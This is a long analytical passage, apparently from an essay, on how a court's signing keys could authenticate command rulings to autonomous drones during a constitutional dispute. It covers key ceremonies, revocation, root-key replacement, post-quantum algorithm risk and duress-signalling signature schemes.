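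A short emergency script leaves out safeguards, so Baker might fake an emergency to make the court use it. The emergency session should therefore have no power to create keys, certify judges or change a trust anchor. ICANN's emergency rules are broader and let staff make a temporary root key outside both sites and publish it as a new trust anchor. The people who run the internet's address-checking software can telephone a colleague before deciding whether to believe the announcement. A drone can't do that, so it might accept a new anchor published by Baker.

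Regular ceremonies also give staff practice. ICANN has held more than 60 since 2010, so its staff have had many chances to find worn locks and confusing instructions. A court that might rule on a question of command only once in a generation could rehearse every three months by signing an order that tells the drones to change nothing and send back a receipt.

### Witnesses from rival parties

ICANN's external witnesses must come from outside ICANN and its affiliate, but they have no particular reason to suspect each other. A court could invite observers from the parties that compete for power, as many countries do when they count votes. Each observer would look for tricks that helped the other side. If the observers from Adams's and Baker's parties both signed a sheet with the nine hashes, neither party could easily claim later that the keys were false.

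A party that expects to lose in court might stay away from the ceremony or walk out to discredit the keys. The rules should let observers record an objection and demand that a step be repeated once, but not stop the ceremony. If a party refuses a proper invitation, the ceremony should go ahead, and the record should include the invitation. Observers from two large parties might overlook a trick aimed at a third, so at least one witness should come from outside politics, perhaps from a foreign court.

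Rival observers would be more dangerous at an emergency signing. Baker's observer would learn where the judges were and could telephone his soldiers. The court could instead give both parties' observers the recording after the judges had moved.

### A second site

ICANN keeps copies of the root key in Virginia and California, so a fire or a broken lock at one site doesn't have to stop the signing. Staff carry copies of a new key between the sites in tamper-evident bags. If anyone loses track of a copy on the way, ICANN must treat the key as compromised and not use it. Each site has different representatives, so an accident that kept one group away would leave the other site's seven available.

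The second copy of the key gives thieves another target. Both of ICANN's sites are also in the same country, which would be a serious weakness if Baker controlled that country's police and army.

Judges who carry their own signing devices need a safe place with cameras, a clean computer for checking the text and a way to send the ruling. They don't need copies of their keys at a second site, but the root keys used for certificates do need backups, because a fire could otherwise prevent the court from certifying a new judge. The court and the legislature should keep theirs in different places so that one raid can't capture both, and at least one backup of each could be in an embassy abroad.

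### Live broadcast

ICANN broadcasts its ceremonies live, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invites the public to watch. A broadcast is a cheap safeguard for a court making its keys in peacetime. Thousands of viewers would see a soldier enter the room, and they would have their own copies of the footage if somebody later edited the official version. A broadcast does little against a threat to a judge's family, although the judge could at least refuse to continue in front of an audience.

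The drawback is that an attacker learns where to go. *KSK Ceremony 60* (Foley, 2025) announced the place and date of the February 2026 ceremony on 22 August 2025, nearly six months ahead. Volunteers guarding the internet's root key can probably accept that risk. If five judges announced when and where they would sign a ruling against Baker, he could have soldiers waiting, and even live video of an unannounced signing might reveal the building.

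For an emergency signing, the court could record the session, publish only the recording's hash, and release the footage once the judges had left. Anyone could then use the hash to check that nobody had edited the footage since the hash was published. But if soldiers entered the room during the signing, the public would find out too late. A few people beyond Baker's reach, such as judges of a foreign court, should therefore watch live without being told the location, and have an agreed way to raise the alarm.

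## Who can revoke or replace a key when authority is in dispute?

Suppose the foreign judges watching an emergency signing see soldiers enter the room and lead away two judges with their signing devices. Baker now has two of the nine keys. The keys will keep producing valid signatures until somebody revokes them by telling every machine that checks signatures to stop accepting them. Revocation is routine in peacetime, but during a dispute over command, a forged revocation is as useful as a forged ruling because it determines whose rulings the machines accept.

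### Withdrawing a key from a drone out of contact

The oldest method is a revocation list. The issuer of the judges' certificates signs a list of the withdrawn ones and gives the date of the next list. A drone can check its copy while offline, but if it lost contact on Monday, it will accept a key stolen on Tuesday because its list predates the theft.

An online status check gives fresher information, because the drone queries the issuer's server about one certificate and gets a signed answer. Its designers have to decide what it does if no answer comes. Most web browsers accepted the certificate anyway, since status servers often failed and users blamed the browser. An attacker who controlled the network could therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the answer. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared the check in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. If a drone instead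 rejected every unconfirmed signature, Baker could make it reject the court's rulings by jamming the answers.

Short-lived certificates need no revocation message. The issuer renews each one every few days and revokes a key by not renewing its certificate. In 2025, Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, closed its online service for checking certificate status. It now offers certificates that last about six days.

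A root key can also revoke the operational keys it authorized. It is kept offline and used to sign a numbered list of the current keys, in this case the nine judges' keys. Each new list replaces the last, so one message can remove a stolen key and add its replacement.

The methods have very different effects on a drone that has been out of contact for a week when a ruling finally reaches it:

| Method | What the drone does |
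|---|---|
| Revocation list | Accepts a key stolen since its last list |
| Online check, carrying on without an answer | Accepts any revoked key |
| Online check, refusing without an answer | Rejects every ruling, genuine or forged |
| Three-day certificates | Rejects a key revoked more than three days ago, and accepts a genuine ruling that carries fresh certificates |
| Numbered list signed with the root key | Accepts a stolen key until a newer list arrives |

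Certificates that expire after three days seem best here, because the court can send fresh ones with the ruling and the drone needs only a working clock to check whether they have expired. But the office that renews them must never close. If Baker locks it on a Friday, all nine certificates will have expired by Monday night, and drones will reject a lawful court's rulings even though no one has stolen a key.

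### DigiNotar, 2011

The owner of a compromised key may also prefer to keep quiet about it. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, including many of the Dutch government's. An intruder broke into its network in June 2011 and in July used its systems to sign more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered all of Google's sites. The company noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and did not tell the public about the break-in.

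In late August an Iranian user of Google's Chrome browser reported a warning about a certificate that other browsers accepted. Chrome rejected the certificate because the browser had a built-in list of the keys that Google really used. The security firm Fox-IT later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had probably received the false certificate. Somebody had apparently used it to spy on people's email.

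DigiNotar couldn't revoke every certificate the intruder had made, because its records were incomplete. Until 1 September, its status server also answered "good" for any certificate not on its blacklist, even one the company had no record of issuing. The company then changed the server to approve only certificates on record. A court should apply the same rule from the start by having its drones accept only keys listed as current.

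The browser makers removed DigiNotar's trust anchor from their software without waiting for the company to finish revoking certificates, which ended its authority over most of the web within days. At first they kept trusting the certificates it had issued under the Dutch state's root key, which the government said were safe. Then Fox-IT found that the intruder had also reached the servers that issued those certificates. In the early hours of 3 September the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that the state no longer trusted DigiNotar, and the government took over the running of the company.

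The Dutch government knowingly left a compromised certificate issuer in force for a few days, because so many public services depended on its certificates that sudden revocation would have done more harm. At the government's request, Microsoft held back its blocking update in the Netherlands for about a week while officials installed replacements. A court might face the same choice if revoking its keys would put every drone on hold during a war.

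DigiNotar went bankrupt that month. The government and the browser makers hadn't needed its consent, but the response worked because they wanted the same thing. In Baker's country, whoever writes the drones' software has the role closest to a browser maker's.

### Silencing a court, or inventing one

The central difficulty in replacing keys during a dispute is that the powers needed to do it can be abused, a problem much older than cryptography. Someone who can revoke a court's keys can stop automated forces from accepting its rulings, and someone who can install a new trust anchor can create a false court by certifying allies as its judges. But if no one had either power, a stolen key would stay valid forever.

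England's Great Seal was an engraved metal stamp whose impression in wax authenticated the Crown's most important acts, such as the writs that summoned Parliament. In May 1642, shortly before the civil war, Lord Keeper Edward Littleton, who had custody of the seal, let a messenger carry it from London to Charles I in York, and soon followed. Parliament still controlled the capital and much of the administration, but it could not issue documents under the Great Seal.

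Making another seal was awkward because counterfeiting the Great Seal was treason, and the House of Lords resisted for months. But in November 1643 Parliament brought a new seal into use under six commissioners. It also declared that anything the King had sealed without Parliament's consent since the old seal left London was void. In modern terms, Parliament revoked the old key and installed a new trust anchor on its own authority.

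For more than two years England had two Great Seals, the King's and Parliament's. Recipients could tell them apart, but whether to obey a sealed document depended largely on whose army was nearby. When a royal messenger brought writs under the King's seal to London, Parliament's side hanged him as a spy. After the King's wartime capital, Oxford, surrendered in 1646, Parliament had a smith break the King's captured seal in front of both houses.

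In December 1688, with William of Orange's army approaching, James II burned unsent writs for a new parliament and dropped the Great Seal into the Thames as he fled. He seems to have hoped that nobody could lawfully summon a parliament without it. William, advised by peers and former members of the Commons, instead sent letters calling for an elected convention. The convention offered him and his wife Mary the throne in February 1689, then passed an act declaring itself a parliament.

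In both crises people accepted a new key that nobody had authorized with the old one. This helped prolong a war in 1643 and spared England a long paralysis in 1689. Drones can't improvise in this way. Their designers could add a procedure for replacing lost keys without the old holders' consent, but Baker would study that procedure first.

### How The Update Framework replaces a root

The Update Framework requires holders on both the old and new root lists to sign any change to the list. Suppose the drones' root list is at version 7 and names nine holders, of whom five must sign. Version 8 takes effect only if at least five holders on the old list and at least five on the new one sign it. The old holders' signatures show that the previous authority consented, and the new holders' signatures show that they have working keys, so a typing error can't leave control with people who are unable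 to sign.

A drone that has been in storage since version 7 can't go straight to version 11. It must also obtain versions 8, 9 and 10, and check each version against the one before. It doesn't have to trust whoever delivers them, because it can verify each one itself. The rule therefore suits a unit that has been out of contact for a long time, provided someone eventually delivers every missing version.

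If Baker captures two holders and their keys, the other seven can sign version 8, which drops the two and names replacements. If he captures five, he can sign a version 8 that names nine allies as the new holders, and they will supply the new signatures. The drones will accept it, and the four free holders cannot reverse this through the framework. Somebody would have to install a new anchor another way, perhaps by visiting every drone.

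If Baker only copies the five keys and their owners escape, each side can sign its own version 8 of the list. The force could split permanently if drones accept whichever version arrives first and reject the other, because every later list builds on the one before it. As with contradictory rulings, drones should compare lists with each other and go on hold if they find two different valid lists with the same number.

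Raising the threshold makes a takeover harder but also hampers recovery. If Baker takes keys away from their holders, the results for a list of nine are:

| Signatures required | Free holders can remove his keys | Nobody can change the list | Baker can rewrite the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | He has up to 4 | Never | He has 5 or more |
| 6 | He has up to 3 | He has 4 or 5 | He has 6 or more |
| 7 | He has up to 2 | He has 3 to 6 | He has 7 or more |

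The arrangement in the middle column is dangerous if the judges also hold the root keys. With a root threshold of seven and a ruling threshold of five, Baker could capture five judges and forge rulings for months while nobody could remove their keys. People other than the judges should hold the root keys, in separate buildings.

Replacing keys can also undo the damage from a ruling with an extremely high sequence number, which would otherwise block all later rulings. When certain keys change, The Update Framework's software deletes the version numbers it had stored. A drone that did this carelessly might accept ruling 41, for Baker, again. The court can prevent that by replacing at least five of the nine judges' keys at once. No old ruling could then have more than four valid signatures, and the judges would sign the current ruling again with the new keys.

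### Changing the internet's root key

Replacing a key can take years even when nobody objects. The internet's root key had been in use since 2010, and ICANN planned to replace it in October 2017. In the months before, address-checking software sent contradictory reports of which root keys it trusted, and some reports listed keys that had never existed in the root. According to Wessels and Arends (2026), who work for Verisign and ICANN, the operators postponed the change for a year to find out why, and used the time to contact software developers and network operators who had not added the new key. The change went ahead in October 2018 with a few disruptions.

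IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes two ways for software to get a new root key. The vendor can include the key in a software update, or the software can accept it after it has appeared under the old key's signature for 30 days. If a thief used a stolen root key to introduce one of his own, the real operators could publish a list of keys without it, and software that received this list would restart the 30-day count.

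If drones waited 30 days before accepting a new key, Baker could take over a squadron only by blocking the court's messages to it for that whole time while getting his own through. But the court would have to wait just as long to introduce an emergency key.

For the next change, ICANN published the new key in January 2025, 21 months before using it. Both keys were valid in the meantime, as ICANN (2026) explained in May. The switch took place on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. Four days later ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned, though it had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. The operators are due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* schedules the old key's deletion for 29 April and the next root key's creation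 for 30 April.

In both key changes, more than 95 percent of the reporting systems had the new key about 500 days after its publication. Some 3.5 percent still hold the key from 2010, which the operators revoked in 2019. In a force of 20,000 drones, the same proportions would leave up to 1,000 without the court's new key after 16 months, and about 700 that still accepted a key revoked seven years earlier. An army should do better than this because it can inspect its own machines, whereas ICANN can't inspect other people's. Old equipment in forgotten depots would still be the most likely to miss a change, and a claimant who needed drones might well search for it.

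### Court, legislature, both, or the calendar

The judges will usually be the first to know that a colleague is missing, so the court could act fastest. The safest way to revoke the missing judge's key is with a statement signed using that key. Each judge could prepare such a statement in advance and leave it with several trusted people, who would release it if the judge disappeared. A thief who found the statement could use it only to cancel that judge's key. The internet's root keys are revoked in a similar way, with a signature made using the key being revoked.

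Giving judges power over each other's keys is riskier. A majority of five could revoke the keys of the four dissenters, and a court that Baker had captured would not revoke its own judges' keys.

The legislature could supply an outside check, but its majority may belong to Baker's party. If a simple vote is enough to revoke judges' keys, that majority could prevent the court from signing the ruling by revoking them just beforehand. The legislature may also be out of session or under siege when a stolen key needs to be revoked. Requiring the court and the legislature to agree would stop either from revoking judges' keys on its own. But a stolen key would stay valid while they argued, and Baker could block its revocation by obstructing either institution.

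If certificates simply expire and no one has the power to revoke them, the decision about who keeps a key moves to the day of renewal. No one has to decide anything before then, so no one is worth threatening until that day. When certificates last only three days, whoever renews them can effectively revoke one by refusing to renew it, without giving a reason or following a procedure. Certificates that last a year limit that power, but they also let a thief use a stolen key for up to a year.

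A mixture of these seems better than any one alone. Five judges could suspend a colleague's key for seven days, with no more than two keys suspended at once, and only the court and the legislature together could permanently revoke a key or certify a new one. At least seven keys would always remain active, which is enough to sign a ruling if their holders are free. Suspension should need five signatures because a smaller number would help Baker. If three sufficed, he could capture three judges, suspend two more and leave the court with four free keys, one too few to sign. The certificates could also expire after a few months, as a last resort if both institutions failed to act.

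Such a rule protects against the capture of a few judges. But if Baker holds five, he can sign both rulings and suspensions, and the only remedy left is the root list.

### Control of software updates

All these rules depend on software that somebody at the defence ministry can presumably change. One update could delete the signature check, or replace the trust anchor so that the check still runs but accepts signatures from a different authority. Either change would give the army's engineers more power than the judges, regardless of the constitution.

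Browser makers can already block certificates on the web. In October 2026 the makers of most major browsers blocked eight certificates from the Indian issuer eMudhra because of weak keys, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026). They acted in their users' interest, but Baker's engineers could block the judges' certificates in the same way.

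One response is to divide the authority to update the drones. The part of a drone that checks rulings could be separate from the rest, and a small program fixed at the factory could reject any change to that part not signed by both the ministry and the legislature. The ministry could still update the navigation or radio by itself. To get around this, Baker would have to open up the drones and replace parts. If each drone took an hour, 100 teams working around the clock would need more than eight days for 20,000 drones. Hundreds of technicians would know what they were doing, and some might refuse or talk.

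If the program is permanently set at the factory, it is hard to repair later. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the security of sensitive US government systems, warned about this problem in systems that include military command and control and weapons. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the protections built into hardware "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". The agency also warned that neglecting them at purchase could "require costly hardware replacement", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

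The legislature could publish the hash of every approved version of the checking software and send inspectors to compare it with the software on the drones. If somebody had altered 5 percent of the drones, a random sample of 60 would include at least one altered drone about 95 percent of the time. The inspectors would have to read the drones' memory with their own equipment rather than rely on the drones' reports.

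Both measures would force a government to prepare for longer and involve more people, and would raise the chance of discovery before the dispute began. They would not stop a government with loyal engineers and a year to prepare. A legislature could still refuse to pay for the drones if it found in peacetime that a check was missing, but it would not have that leverage over Baker if it found out only on the night of the ruling.

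### Tightening the check after extortion

Revoking a key casts doubt on everything it signed. A thief can put last year's date on a forgery, so the drones would have to reject the court's old rulings or rely on somebody's record of when each appeared. In *Monotone Signatures*, Naccache, Pointcheval and Tymen (2001) proposed a way to avoid this. They were thinking of passports and banknotes, which are expensive to replace, whereas border posts can occasionally update their checking equipment. In their scenario, kidnappers force an authority to publish its signing keys, and then test the keys and start issuing perfect forgeries. The three researchers doubt that dividing the key among several people would help, because the attacker can coerce enough of them.

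One suggestion is that an authority should always satisfy more conditions than anyone checks. Suppose an authority issues only prime numbers but tells inspectors to check only that each number is whole. A blackmailer who learns the inspectors' rule through extortion starts issuing numbers such as 15 and 22. The authority then announces that only primes count, so all its earlier numbers pass the new check and most of the blackmailer's fail. The checks are "monotone" because anything that passes a later one also passes every earlier one.

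For signatures, the authority can hide the extra conditions in a random-looking string of bits (ones and zeros). Secret keys determine some of the bits, and after an extortion the authority reveals enough keys to check, say, 20 of them. A forger who guessed these bits would pass about once in a million tries, but he can then use the revealed keys to calculate the right bits for future forgeries. This version therefore works only against a forger who stops as soon as the check changes, and Baker would continue.

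The stronger version leaves room for several signatures on each document. Suppose each ruling has ten signature slots. A judge puts real signatures, made with four different keys, in slots 2, 5, 6 and 9, and random filler in the others. The drones hold public keys for slots 2 and 5 only. When Baker demands the signing keys, the judge gives him the ones for slots 2 and 5, and he finds that the drones accept his forgeries. Once the judge is free, the court publishes the public key for slot 6. Every genuine ruling, however old, already has a valid signature in that slot, but Baker's have only filler. He can't add the missing signatures, because he can't work out the signing key from the public key.

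The filler has to look exactly like a signature. The toy RSA scheme is unsuitable because its signature for a given text is always the same, while filler would vary. Naccache and colleagues use Schnorr signatures, which look like random numbers to anyone without the public key. Each slot takes 320 bits, so ten slots would add only 400 bytes to a ruling. The paper also gives a variant that halves the size.

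This would suit a court well in one respect, because a message that only adds a condition can't make a forged ruling valid. Drones would have to be very cautious about a message that adds a key, since someone could use it to set up a fake court. An added condition could still silence the court by requiring a signature that nobody can make. To prevent this, the factory could store the hashes of ten public keys in each drone, four real and six dummies, and the drone would add a condition only if the published key's hash matched one of them. The dummies would keep Baker from counting the real keys.

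Baker might still guess that the judge was holding something back and continue the threats. Under this design, he can't know when he has everything, which protects the court's keys but could be terrible for the judge. The keys for slots 6 and 9 would also have to be in a second device hidden elsewhere, or Baker would get all four keys by seizing the first device.

Monotone signatures protect against extorted keys, but not against coerced signing. If Baker forces a judge to sign with both devices, the ruling will have valid signatures in all four slots and will pass every later check. Detecting the coercion would require a duress signal hidden in the signature itself.

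### When the algorithm breaks

Everything so far assumes that Baker has to take keys from people. If somebody found a fast way to calculate real signing keys from public ones, as anyone can in the toy scheme, Baker could calculate all nine judges' keys, and the root keys too if they used the same mathematics. Thresholds, guards and hardware modules would not stop him. Revocation would also fail, because he could sign the revocations himself and meet both of The Update Framework's thresholds with calculated keys.

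The signature scheme HAWK shows how quickly this can happen. In May 2026, it was one of nine new schemes that NIST advanced to a third round of evaluation, according to Smith's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization* (2026). All nine were meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA and related schemes if engineers manage to build them large enough. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's researchers had found with an AI model. The attack ran in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), which adds that anyone could check it by seeing whether it recovered keys and signed chosen messages. No system in use depended on HAWK. Its designers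 later withdrew it, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software repair won't remove them. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but they urge a move to the post-quantum standards, so they presumably mean the older public-key methods, the family that includes RSA. Both companies are bringing forward their own migration by several years, to the first half of 2027.

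A court starting today should therefore not rely on RSA alone, but the replacements are new. The main new signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum method that would, in theory, solve some of these problems faster than earlier methods. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of 21 independent cryptographers, found that the method falls far short of breaking the standard. At the sizes used in practice, it is slower than attacks that are already impractical. Anthropic still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest algorithms available, but said the results lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices ML-DSA uses, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical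 Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

American military machines will depend on that type of lattice. The NSA requires the strongest version of ML-DSA for signatures at every level of classification, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. The Pentagon wants quantum-resistant cryptography in its high-impact systems by 2030 and in the rest of the force by 2031, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. That is fast, since earlier changes of algorithm took 10 to 20 years from standard to full use, according to the NIST road map described in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December NIST promised to retire the old algorithms even sooner but gave no dates.

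The best protection is probably to have each judge sign twice, using algorithms with unrelated mathematics, and to have the drones require both signatures. The review group recommends such combinations, and designs that let users replace a broken scheme quickly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. If one algorithm fails, Baker still can't forge the other signature. The court can keep issuing rulings while engineers prepare a replacement, and sign the new root list with the surviving algorithm. Double signing also guards against faulty programming, which *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) treats as a serious risk in the new software. The drones need anchors for both algorithms before they leave the factory, because an anchor sent after a break would be backed only by a doubtful signature.

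SLH-DSA, a standard that relies only on hash functions, is a natural partner for ML-DSA. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* points out that the lattice attack does not affect it. However, its signatures are larger. At the highest security level, the compact version of an SLH-DSA signature takes 29,792 bytes, compared with 4,627 for an ML-DSA signature. Five judges signing with both would add about 172 kilobytes to an order that might otherwise fit in a text message. A poor radio link carrying 10,000 bits a second would need more than two minutes to deliver the order, giving a jammer that long to interrupt it.

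The court would also have to protect its old rulings. Once a signature algorithm is broken, a forged ruling dated 2024 can look the same as a real one. Eurasia Review's *When AI Accelerates Mathematics, Can Global Digital Trust Keep Up?* recommends preserving long-lived records with independent evidence of their dates. A court could do this by depositing the hash of each ruling with several foreign archives on the day it signs. The article also suggests withdrawing an algorithm as an exercise and measuring how long a system takes to recover. A court could add this exercise to its quarterly rehearsals.

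A merely rumoured break in the signature algorithm could help Baker nearly as much as a real one. His ministry could announce on the eve of the ruling that a secret discovery had compromised the judges' keys, and revoke all nine as a precaution. The court couldn't easily refute this, because real discoveries of this kind now stay secret for good reasons. If the drones require two signatures from unrelated algorithms, the court can reply that even a true report about one algorithm is no reason to stop accepting rulings that carry both signatures.

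## Can a signer secretly mark a ruling as coerced?

Suppose the court has issued ruling 42 for Adams. Baker's soldiers then seize five of the judges and their signing devices, and demand a ruling 43 that puts Baker back in command. The soldiers could kill the judges if they refuse. The judges might instead sign a ruling that satisfies Baker but contains a duress signal, a hidden mark that shows a chosen recipient, the authenticator, that they were forced to sign.

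### A second PIN

Home alarms already use the simplest form of duress code. The owner has a normal code and a panic code. Both switch off the siren, but the panic code also silently calls for help. A judge's signing device could likewise accept two PINs and add a hidden mark to the ruling whenever the judge entered the second.

Clark and Hengartner (2008), in *Panic Passwords*, showed that two passwords protect people only in a narrow range of cases. They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, watches what the victim types, and can make the victim repeat the process. In their main example, a robber forces someone to withdraw money from a cash machine that issues marked notes when given a panic PIN. The robber can't recognise marked notes on the spot, so he demands two withdrawals with two different PINs, knowing that one bundle must be clean. Clark and Hengartner call this an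 iteration attack.

A burglar facing a silent alarm can't try both codes, because that would guarantee a call to the police. But in a forced-randomisation attack, he makes the victim write down both codes and then picks one at random, which gives him an even chance of avoiding the alarm.

Clark and Hengartner didn't consider courts, but both attacks would work on judges. If the authenticator assessed each signature separately, Baker could have every judge sign twice, once with each PIN, and would get an unmarked signature from each. The authenticator should therefore treat everything a judge signs as coerced once one signature carries a mark. Baker would then have to toss a coin to choose which PIN each judge uses. If he held five judges, he would need all five signatures to be unmarked, and his chance would be one in 32. If he held all nine, he would still need only five unmarked signatures,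 and his chance would rise to one in two.

As one remedy, Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account for a while if anyone enters two different valid passwords within a set period. The lock must not depend on which password is the panic one, because the robber could then use it to tell them apart. This works against a robber who has to leave soon. But if the attacker knows that the victim has just logged in normally, any password that triggers the lock must be the panic one. Baker would be in this position if he caught a judge shortly after the signing of ruling 42. He might also welcome the lock if he only wanted to stop the court from signing.

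Against an attacker with plenty of time, the victim needs more panic passwords than the attacker can exhaust. The simplest rule is that every password except the real one signals panic, but then a typing error raises a false alarm. Clark and Hengartner suggest a password of five dictionary words instead. Any other five dictionary words signal panic, and the system rejects anything else as an error, including many typing mistakes. A dictionary of 25,000 words gives nearly 10 billion trillion combinations. A judge could invent new ones for days without giving away the real one, and picking from a written list wouldn't help Baker if the real password wasn't on it. Another version uses clicks on a series of five pictures, where, for example, any face is a valid place to click.

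A fixed stock of decoys doesn't offer this protection. *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation*, a 2026 paper on hiding computations inside encrypted data, acknowledges this limit in its own design. The user prepares a set number of decoys in advance, and each round of coercion can use some up. The user can't make convincing new ones after the coercion has started.

An attacker could also exploit the process for replacing forgotten passwords by forcing the victim to request a new one. For serious cases, Clark and Hengartner see no alternative to setting and resetting passwords in a controlled place free of coercion. A court could make this part of its key ceremony.

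### Hiding the mark from someone who reads everything

The PIN reaches only the device, so the mark still has to travel with the ruling, in full view of Baker and perhaps the whole country. Some signature schemes mix a random number into each signature. Well-encrypted text looks random, so a device can use an encrypted message as that number. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons showed how to do this with a standard American signature scheme.

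Imanda and Rasmussen (2023), in *Ask for Alice*, use a similar channel for people who live with an abuser. When a web browser opens a secure connection, it sends the website a random number. In their design, the browser can replace this number with an encrypted call for help, and an ordinary website that has joined the scheme passes the call to a central coordination point. Imanda and Rasmussen prove that an abuser who can watch the screen, control the network and read the contents of the connection still can't tell whether a batch of these numbers contains a call for help. But they assume that he was absent when the victim enrolled and can't extract the secrets stored in the device.

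Baker may have engineers who can extract them. Håstad, Jonsson and colleagues designed funkspiel schemes for this case in 2000, with smartcards such as bank cards in mind. The name is German for "radio game" and comes from a captured wartime radio operator. If a card detected a break-in and erased its secrets, the thief would notice and could throw it away and escape. In *Funkspiel Schemes* (2013), the card changes its secret instead, so that it seems to go on working while the bank receives an alarm.

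If a court used the scheme, the judge's device and the authenticator would store the same secret at enrolment. For each ruling, the device would put its current secret through a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. It would use one part of the result to compute a short code for the ruling, keep the other part as its next secret, and erase the old secret. The authenticator would have the same starting secret, so it could repeat these steps to check the code.

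If the device detects tampering, it overwrites the current secret with a random value. It keeps producing normal-looking codes, but they no longer match the authenticator's. A panic password could trigger the same change, though the original paper's design relies on the hardware to detect the attack.

Changing the secret at every step hides the switch. Suppose the device used one fixed secret, and Baker opened the device after the judge had freely signed ruling 42. He could recompute the published code for ruling 42 with the secret he found. If the result didn't match, he would know that the device had replaced its secret. When the secret changes each time, the device has already erased the one it used for ruling 42. Baker finds only a random-looking string, and because he can't run the calculation backwards, he can't tell whether it came from the erased secret or is a random replacement.

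Håstad and colleagues require a scheme to be stealthy and unforgeable. In the test for stealth, an attacker can choose messages, see their codes, and break into the device at a moment of his choice. A coin toss decides whether the device overwrites its secret. The attacker then sees everything in the device's memory and has to guess the result of the toss. The scheme is stealthy if he can do only negligibly better than chance. Unforgeability means that once the device has overwritten its secret, he can't produce a code that the receiver will accept. A scheme needs both properties because leaving the secret unchanged would be perfectly stealthy but allow forgeries, and erasing it would prevent forgeries but reveal the alarm.

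The codes can be short. A forger guessing a code of about ten bits would succeed about once in 1,024 tries and be caught the rest of the time.

The permanent change also protects judges against an iteration attack, because entering the real password does not restore a secret that a panic password has overwritten. The device would also have to replace its stored record of the real password with the false one, or Baker could open the device and compare them. However, a judge who entered a panic password by accident would have to enrol again before signing anything that the authenticator would accept.

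A funkspiel code can also create a false alarm. Anyone who can alter the message in transit can spoil the code, and the receiver will conclude that somebody has broken into the device. Baker could make the genuine ruling for Adams look coerced in this way. Håstad and colleagues propose protecting the code with an ordinary signature or a similar check. A drone or authenticator would then discard a message with a spoiled code as a forgery and wait for an intact copy.

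### Showing the coercer false records

Besides the device's present memory, Baker could demand the judge's original secrets and every random number the device has used, then recalculate all the judge's past signatures to check them. Håstad and colleagues offer a variant that passes such an inspection. The sender and receiver share two secrets and a long random list that determines which secret to use for each message. Under attack, the device keeps the used part of the list, which agrees with its past messages, and scrambles the rest. A forger then has an even chance of using the right secret each time, so ten forgeries in a row would all pass about once in 1,024 attempts. Those odds may be good enough for catching bank fraud, but Baker needs only one forged ruling to pass, so the court would have to use more secrets, for example 1,024 instead of two.

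*On the Incoercibility of Digital Signatures* (Fraser, Garms and Quaglia, 2023) presents a more complete solution with four main operations. The signer uses Sign normally and FakeSign under duress. Anyone can run Verify, which accepts both kinds of signature. Authenticate requires the authenticator's private key and accepts only signatures made with Sign.

Suppose a judge has an ordinary signing key and a secret number, 52. When the judge enrols, the device encrypts 52 so that only the authenticator can read it, and publishes the result as part of the judge's public key. When the judge signs a ruling freely, the device hashes the ruling together with 52, encrypts the hash for the authenticator, and signs both the ruling and the encrypted hash with the ordinary key. If Baker coerces the judge, the judge tells Baker that the secret number is 81, and the device uses 81 in place of 52.

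Anyone can check the ordinary signature, which is valid in both cases. The authenticator decrypts the number in the judge's public key, gets 52, and computes the expected hash. If the judge used 81, the hashes differ. The authenticator learns that the signature is fake but can't sign for the judge. In the basic funkspiel scheme, the authenticator holds the same secret as the device and could produce valid codes itself. The mark is separate from the ordinary signature, so the method also works with schemes that leave no room for a hidden message, such as the toy RSA scheme. Every ruling carries an encrypted hash, so its presence isn't suspicious.

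The weak point is the encrypted 52 in the public key. Secure encryption mixes in a random number, and Baker can demand to see it. With ordinary encryption, he could encrypt 81 using that random number and find that the result didn't match the published text. The judge therefore needs deniable encryption, which lets the sender calculate a false random number that makes the published text look like an encryption of 81. The judge must also calculate one for every ruling signed freely in the past, so that all of them appear to contain 81.

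Deniable encryption is difficult to build. In the original 1997 version, reducing the risk of detection makes the encrypted text longer. *Deniable Encryption in a Quantum World* (Coladangelo, Goldwasser and Vazirani, 2021) reports that the only fully efficient designs at that time relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from. The version built on the most concrete assumptions was not secure against quantum computers. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that the efficiency of their signatures depends on deniable encryption. A court might be able to use ordinary encryption if its signing devices never disclosed their random numbers, but it would then be relying on the hardware again.

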